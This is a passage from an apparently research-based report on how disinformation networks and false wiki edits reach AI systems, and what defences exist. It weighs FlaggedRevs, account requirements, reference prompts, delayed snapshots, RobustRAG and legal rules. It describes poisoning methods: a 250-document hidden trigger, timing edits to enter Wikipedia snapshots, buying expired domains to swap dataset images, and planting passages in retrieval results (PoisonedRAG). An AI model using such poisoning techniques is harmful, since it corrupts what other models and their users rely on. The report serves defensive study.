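DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and cites the experiment in which 250 documents gave models a hidden trigger. The comparison is weak because Pravda's claims, unlike that trigger, compete with much other writing about the war.

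They also compete with openly Russian propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media in a filtered version of Common Crawl covering 2013 to 2025. That is about 200 times the number of Pravda pages, although the state media count includes repeat copies of many articles.

Li and colleagues also found that training data can develop something like a data void. In 2013, governments controlled the outlets behind 39% of the English state-media pages, and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC supplied the rest. By 2025 the controlled share was 93%. The latest jump seems to have happened mainly because independent outlets blocked the crawlers, while the controlled ones mostly didn't. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in a companion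 collection and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. Models have much less other text to learn from in those languages.

### Intent, exposure and effect

People who argue about grooming often use evidence of intent, exposure or effect to draw conclusions about one of the others. Intent is what the network's operators hope to achieve. Exposure is whether their text gets into an archive, a search index or the passages a chatbot reads. Effect is whether the chatbot's answer differs from what it would have been without that text. Operators can try to influence AI and fail, or change an answer by accident when they only wanted to get round sanctions.

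Dougan's speech is evidence about intent. The Wikipedia links, the 40,000 archived pages and the citations in answers show exposure, but a citation doesn't prove an effect. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda used the link to support a false claim. Another ten presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports", a subtler success for the network. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or came from known disinformation.

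To measure an effect, researchers have to change what the model receives. GDI tried this with Claude by blocking 191 sites linked to hostile states. Such sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. But Claude agreed with the claim about as often, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the model may have been following the wording of the question.

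The evidence of an effect is better for state media in general. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to read before asking about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was largest for articles in English, which governments write for foreigners. On the effects of training, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of government influence on models. In one experiment, which Li and colleagues describe, further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Nobody has published a comparable result for Pravda.

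### A test that could separate the explanations

The audits can't separate grooming from data voids, because the two usually occur together. Where good sources are missing, Pravda pages often make up a large share of what is left. An experiment could vary the two independently. Researchers would choose several hundred obscure false claims and intercept the chatbot's search results, as Zhang and colleagues did with invented products. For each claim, they would supply either one Pravda page or fifty, with or without one reliable article refuting the claim. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

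| Search results the chatbot can use | False answers if volume matters most | False answers if missing sources matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Pravda page, no reliable article | Few | Many |
| 50 Pravda pages, no reliable article | Many | Many |
| 1 Pravda page, 1 reliable article | Few | Few |
| 50 Pravda pages, 1 reliable article | Many | Few |

The first and last rows would settle most of the argument. If one good article is enough to outweigh fifty copies of a false story, news organisations and Wikipedia's editors can greatly reduce the problem by covering neglected subjects. Otherwise, companies will have to recognise that the copies come from one source and count them once. The researchers should ask each question several times in both neutral and leading forms, since the audits suggest that wording and chance affect the result.

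Testing whether the Pravda pages affect models through training requires a separate experiment with web search switched off. Researchers could train two copies of an open base model on the same mixture of text, adding the 40,000 Pravda pages to only one, and then ask both about the claims in words that the pages never use. To avoid the cost of training new models, they could instead compare existing models whose training data ended before the pages entered Common Crawl with models whose data ended afterward. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so the researchers would also ask about similar pro-Kremlin claims that Pravda never carried. If the newer models did worse only on the claims that Pravda had carried, that would be the first good evidence that the network had changed what models learn.

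## What stricter safeguards gain and cost

Nearly every false entry described so far went live as soon as somebody saved it. A stricter system would hold back each edit until a person or program had checked it. The check could happen on the wiki, on the way to the AI company, or in the company's own software. Whoever runs the check gains some control over the facts, and any check delays or discourages some good edits.

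### Review before publication

Twenty-four Wikipedias, including the German, Russian, Polish and Arabic editions, adopted a system called FlaggedRevs. It hides edits by new and unregistered users until a trusted volunteer approves them, and readers see the last approved version in the meantime. Each edition has its own criteria for trusted status. The German edition automatically gives it to account holders with at least 300 edits and 30 edit comments.

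Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared 17 of these editions in the year before and the year after they switched the system on. The editions vary widely in size, so they expressed each change in standard deviations, which show how large a change is relative to an edition's normal ups and downs. The table counts an edit as bad if somebody later reverted it.

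| Change in monthly number | Unregistered users | First-time account holders | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| Bad edits submitted | −0.54 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| All edits submitted | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

Readers saw far fewer bad edits, but people kept submitting them. In the lower two rows, only the figures for unregistered users are clearly different from zero, and the researchers are cautious even about those. The share of edits that editors reverted didn't change measurably in any group.

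FlaggedRevs had a small effect on whether newcomers returned. The researchers tracked nearly two million new accounts and IP addresses to see which edited again within 60 days. They estimate that 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits were never published would have returned without FlaggedRevs, and that the system lowered this rate by about 2%. For an unregistered newcomer whose first edit was published, their model implies that the chance of returning fell from about 21% to 20%. The study could have missed moderate effects on the monthly figures, because it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

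How long edits wait depends heavily on the number of reviewers. The German edition had 19,994 people with review rights, and half of the edits by unregistered users waited less than two hours. The Russian edition had 2,422, and half waited more than 13 days. Corrections wait too, so if a trusted user adds a false date to a Russian article and somebody without an account fixes it, readers could see the false date for another two weeks.

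FlaggedRevs works best against crude vandalism, which a reviewer recognises at a glance. Ron Stoner's paragraph about an invented card-game championship might have passed review because it was polite and had a citation. Paid editors can make enough edits to become trusted, and the people in charge of a captured wiki could decide who reviews. FlaggedRevs helps an AI system only if the system reads the approved version of a page, not the latest one.

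Other editions can't easily adopt the system. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations in April 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time they took. The English Wikipedia uses a similar tool, Pending Changes, on a much smaller scale.

### Requiring an account

In October 2020, after a community vote, the Portuguese Wikipedia stopped people from editing articles without an account. Érico (2020), an editor who took part in the debate, reports that unregistered users committed 85% of the vandalism and that some of it stayed in articles for years.

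The Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia* compares the next nine months with the same months a year earlier. In each quarter, editors reverted 44% to 47% fewer edits within 48 hours. Administrators also issued 76% to 86% fewer blocks, partly because they no longer had to block vandals without accounts.

Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, found a much greater downside. They studied 136 wikis on subjects such as games and television shows, all hosted by Wikia (now Fandom). Each wiki had suddenly begun to require accounts, and Hill and Shaw compared the eight weeks before the change with the eight weeks after.

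| | Portuguese Wikipedia, monthly, October–December 2019 and 2020 | Typical Wikia wiki, weekly, just before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits | 24,454 → 13,006 | 44 → 10 |
| Edits that lasted | 180,066 → 178,419 | 617 → 409 |
| New accounts | 12,487 → 14,960 | 6.6 → 8.1 |

On a typical Wikia wiki, the rule prevented about six good edits for every bad one. On the Portuguese Wikipedia, it seems to have prevented about seven bad edits for every good one. One likely reason is that vandalism was more common on the Portuguese Wikipedia, where editors had been reverting about one edit in ten, compared with one in 31 on the Wikia wikis.

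The estimated loss of good edits also depends on the baseline. Lasting edits across all Wikipedias grew by 13.5% between the same two quarters. If the Portuguese edition would otherwise have kept pace, the rule reduced good edits by about 26,000 a month, more than twice the number of bad edits it prevented. But the Foundation's forecast showed no statistically clear loss, and by April–June 2021 lasting edits were 6% above the previous year's level. The Signpost noted that the Portuguese results don't quite match Hill and Shaw's.

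The studies' results for established editors also conflict. On the Wikia wikis, people who already had accounts made about 37% fewer lasting edits after the change. Hill and Shaw think contributions from unregistered people had been giving them something to respond to and improve. Portuguese editors reported less conflict and more time to write. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 14 supported the rule and four opposed it. One opponent argued that editing without an account protects the privacy of people whom established users harass.

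Compulsory registration stops people who vandalise on impulse, but an organised group can register. The fake accounts that helped capture the Croatian Wikipedia were all registered, as was TomWikiAssist, the AI agent that editors banned from the English edition.

### What happens to newcomers when editors reject their work

*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), the best-known warning about strictness, investigates why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia had been falling since 2007. Volunteers examined the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates, and judged whether each person was trying to help. The researchers then checked who was still editing at least two months later.

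Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who stayed fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and didn't recover. Across the whole period, well-meaning newcomers whose edits had been reverted had about 39% lower odds of staying, after allowing for factors such as how many edits they had made.

Reverts made with software tools were associated with a much larger loss, but that estimate is so uncertain that the further reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 3% to 99%.

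These figures don't support the view that reverts alone caused the decline. Even if every newcomer whose edit was reverted had left, the increase in reverts would have lowered the share who stayed from 25.6% to about 22%, only a quarter of the actual fall. Deleted articles, impersonal warnings and changes unrelated to rejection may explain some of the rest. The half-yearly figures are also rough, because each covers only about 80 well-meaning newcomers.

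The pattern does occur elsewhere. The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018) describes a repeat of the analysis on 769 large Wikia wikis. On average, these wikis also grew, levelled off and declined, while newcomers had more edits reverted and stayed less often. The wikis peaked in different years, which counts against explanations such as the rise of Facebook or smartphones. They had too few automated tools for the analysis to test whether such tools made the problem worse. As in the original study, nobody assigned reverts at random, so the people whose edits were reverted may have been less likely to stay anyway.

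Attempts to keep more newcomers have mostly had little effect. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) tested a page that suggests easy tasks to new account holders. According to a review in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), the trial covered 244,060 people on 27 Wikipedias. Newcomers shown the page were slightly more likely to make a first edit, but they didn't stay longer or edit more. A game that taught newcomers how to edit didn't significantly increase their later contributions either. A friendlier welcome page therefore probably won't bring back people who leave because of a new rule.

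This is also a reason to be careful with vandalism detectors. Trokhymovych and colleagues required that their detector's design not unfairly target newer editors, but it still flags unregistered users more often.

### Asking for a source before the edit goes live

Prompting editors is a milder safeguard than blocking them. When a newcomer is about to publish new text without a source, Reference Check prompts them to add one or explain why not. The newcomer can decline and publish anyway.

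The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki* reports a month-long trial on the English Wikipedia in late 2025. In the group with Reference Check, 68% of edits that added new content both included a new reference and remained in place for 48 hours, compared with 56% in the control group.

| Edits that triggered the prompt, or would have | Computer, without → with | Phone, without → with |
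|---|---|---|
| Person finished the edit | 94.0% → 87.6% | 74.1% → 69.4% |
| Published edit survived 48 hours | 75.5% → 77.9% | 56.4% → 66.7% |
| Both, if the two rates can be combined | 71% → 68% | 42% → 46% |

On phones, the prompt seems to have done more good than harm, because it saved more edits than people abandoned. On computers, it may have improved sourcing but lost a few good edits per hundred. The evidence that more edits survived is weaker than the evidence that more of them had references, because in the most cautious analysis the increase in survival could still be due to chance.

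The trial didn't test whether the references supported the text. Someone writing with a chatbot can easily supply an invented source, and a propagandist can cite their own website. The prompt mainly helps honest people who don't know the rules.

### Delaying and checking the copies

A false edit that gets past the wiki can still be stopped before it enters an AI system. Carlini and colleagues, who showed how to time a false edit so that it ends up in a Wikipedia copy, proposed two defences. One is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when the software will reach a particular page. If copying takes a day, an edit that lasts five minutes has about a 0.3% chance of being copied.

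The other defence is to wait before releasing the copy and to apply any reverts that trusted editors make in the meantime. An AI company could do the same with a live feed. Suppose it holds every edit for a time $D$, drops any that editors revert while it waits, and applies later reverts immediately. An error that lasts for a time $L$ on the wiki then reaches users for

$$\text{time in use}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } L\le D\\ L-D & \text{if } L>D\end{cases}$$

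With a one-day delay, about 90% of the reverted edits that Carlini and colleagues studied would never reach users. But a bad citation that lasts 3.7 years would still reach users for nearly all of that time. The delay also holds back accurate news, such as the election of a new president, and gives the trusted editors more power, which is a risk if they are the ones slanting the articles.

Wikimedia doesn't seem to have adopted either defence, although Carlini and colleagues told it about the problem. It has switched to monthly copies, but their timing is just as predictable.

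The defence that did spread protects against a different attack. Many image collections are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace the images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections for $60.

To prevent this, a collection's maintainers can publish a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten collections in the study adopted such checks. However, even a harmless change, such as resizing a picture, makes the file fail the check. A hash, like the checksums on Wikimedia's copies, also doesn't show that the content is true. Neither do the digital signatures that Huaman lists among the marks of a secure knowledge graph, since a company can sign a false statement as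 easily as a true one.

### Checking what the entries say

Some tools check an entry's content. ProVe, which researchers at King's College London described in 2022, tests whether a Wikidata statement's reference supports it. It turns the statement into a sentence, selects the most relevant passages from the cited page, and uses a language model to decide whether they support the sentence, contradict it or do neither. On pages with plenty of text, it was right about support 87.5% of the time. That makes it useful for giving volunteers a list of statements to check, but software that deleted statements based on its results would make millions of mistakes. Many Wikidata references also lead to pages of raw data, which have few passages to compare.

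Language models can also search for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. CLAIRE, a 2025 tool from a Stanford University team, takes a claim from one article, looks for evidence in others and explains any conflict to an editor. The team estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Experienced editors found about 65% more inconsistencies with the tool in the same time. The best fully automated system had an AUC of only 0.75, and a contradiction doesn't show which article is wrong.

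The same method might help against capture if someone applied it across language editions. A tool that compared them could have flagged the Croatian Wikipedia's description of the Jasenovac camp every month, because other large editions contradicted it. Someone would still have to decide which edition was right, and the largest isn't always the most reliable on local matters.

The filter that Peng and colleagues use to remove facts of the wrong type takes fewer resources and is fully automatic. It could remove a person entered as a country's anthem, but probably not the wrong song. It also drops facts about items whose type nobody has recorded properly, so it may remove true facts about poorly described subjects.

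### What an AI company can do

The company's simplest defence is to block known propaganda sites. This removes their pages from search results, but not the claims that other sites have repeated, and it made no clear difference in the Global Disinformation Index's small test with Claude. A blocked publisher can also move cheaply to a new address. The company usually decides alone whom to block, and a publisher blocked by mistake may never find out.

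A stronger rule is to accept a fact only if independent sources agree. Suppose each of three sources has a 5% chance of giving the same false answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3\times 0.05^2\times 0.95+0.05^3\approx 0.7\%$$

If two of the three copied the same Wikidata entry, though, the vote is no safer than that entry alone. The majority is wrong whenever the entry is wrong, which is 5% of the time.

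This kind of copying is common. A false anthem in Wikidata could appear in the summary panel of a Wikipedia article. DBpedia could then extract it from the panel, and Grokipedia could repeat it when adapting the article. All four would agree, but the claim would have only one origin. Counting the websites that repeat a claim fails for the same reason against the Pravda network, which can publish one story on hundreds of sites.

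A company could count origins instead by following references back, grouping pages with nearly identical text, and checking dates. If Wikidata's value for an anthem changed yesterday, a book or archived page from last year can't have copied the change. This works well for settled facts but not for breaking news. Requiring several origins would also remove true claims that only one local newspaper or specialist has reported, and those are often in the languages with the fewest sources.

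RobustRAG, a defence published in 2024, applies voting to the passages a system retrieves. The model answers from each passage separately, so that a planted one can't influence how the model reads the others, and software then combines the answers. This can guarantee a correct answer to some questions as long as the attacker controls only a few of the passages. It would do little against Stoner's championship, because no other page had the right answer. It also wouldn't help if every retrieved passage were planted, as could happen with five planted texts in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

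Retrieving more passages makes it harder for an attacker to control the model's answer with planted ones, but it isn't enough by itself. PoisonedRAG tested this defence by giving the model 50 passages, of which at most five were planted. On one set of questions, the model still gave the attacker's answer 41% of the time.

A better model isn't a complete defence either. Zhao and colleagues found that the language models that reasoned best over knowledge graphs were also more sensitive to false statements planted in those graphs. A model that follows a chain of facts more faithfully is also more likely to follow a false link in it.

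Companies could also show users where a fact came from and when it last changed. If Siri had said that its answer about Bulgaria's anthem came from Wikidata and that someone had edited the value that week, a listener would have had a reason to doubt it and a place to correct it. The date of the last change is more useful than the date the company retrieved the page, because a recent retrieval date can make an old error look new. This remedy suppresses nothing and lets users decide whether to trust the fact, but it depends on people checking, and it is awkward in spoken answers. It also can't reveal a slant that has been in an article for years.

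### Legal rules

Governments can impose some of these safeguards by law. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 puts the heaviest duties on "Category 1" services, which the regulator, Ofcom, identifies by their size and features. These services must let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users.

The Wikimedia Foundation objected that the user-verification duties for Category 1 services don't suit a site where everyone edits the same text. A verified user might be able to stop unverified volunteers from changing or removing what they had written, so volunteers would have to identify themselves to keep editing freely. In August 2025 the High Court dismissed the Foundation's challenge to the rules for choosing Category 1 services. The judge added that the ruling didn't permit Ofcom and the government to significantly impede Wikipedia's work. The duties apply to Wikipedia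 only if Ofcom puts it in that category.

Identity checks would make it harder to run many fake accounts, but not to hire contractors who are willing to give their names. They would also create records that could expose volunteers, such as editors who write about Belarus and have good reason not to prove their identity to anyone.

European Union law deals more with disclosure than with who may edit. Wikipedia has been a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act since 2023. The Wikimedia Foundation must therefore assess risks such as election manipulation and pay for independent audits, but volunteers still decide what the articles say.

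The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Under the official template, the summary lists the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. It can show that a model was trained on Wikipedia, but not whether the copy included a particular false edit. It also doesn't cover the pages a chatbot looks up while answering, where a single false entry has the most influence.

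### Which threat each safeguard answers

The table compares the safeguards by the threats they can reduce. "Biased selection" means a company's choice of sources or facts slants the answers.

| Safeguard | Who decides | Crude vandalism | Capture of a wiki | Biased selection | Planted websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Trusted volunteers | Strong | None, or makes it worse | None | Weak |
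| Compulsory accounts | The wiki's community | Strong | Weak | None | None |
| Delayed copies | Wikimedia or the AI company | Strong | None | None | None |
| Checking references | Toolmakers and volunteers | Partial | Weak | None | Partial |
| Comparing language editions | Whoever settles the conflicts | Partial | Partial | None | Weak |
| Blocking sites | The AI company | None | None | Can make it worse | Partial |
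| Requiring separate origins | The AI company | Strong for well-documented facts | Partial | Can make it worse | Strong for well-documented facts |
| Showing source and date | The user | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Disclosure of training data | Lawmakers | None | None | Partial | Weak |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested all the safeguards against the same set of false entries. Such a test would need to count both the false statements each safeguard stopped and the true ones it delayed or removed.

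Capture is the hardest threat to counter with stricter rules on the wiki itself, because the group in control would enforce them. If edits had needed approval, the Croatian administrators could have blocked a correction before any reader saw it. A safeguard against capture has to come from outside the wiki's own administrators, as the bans on Croatian and Serbian administrators did.
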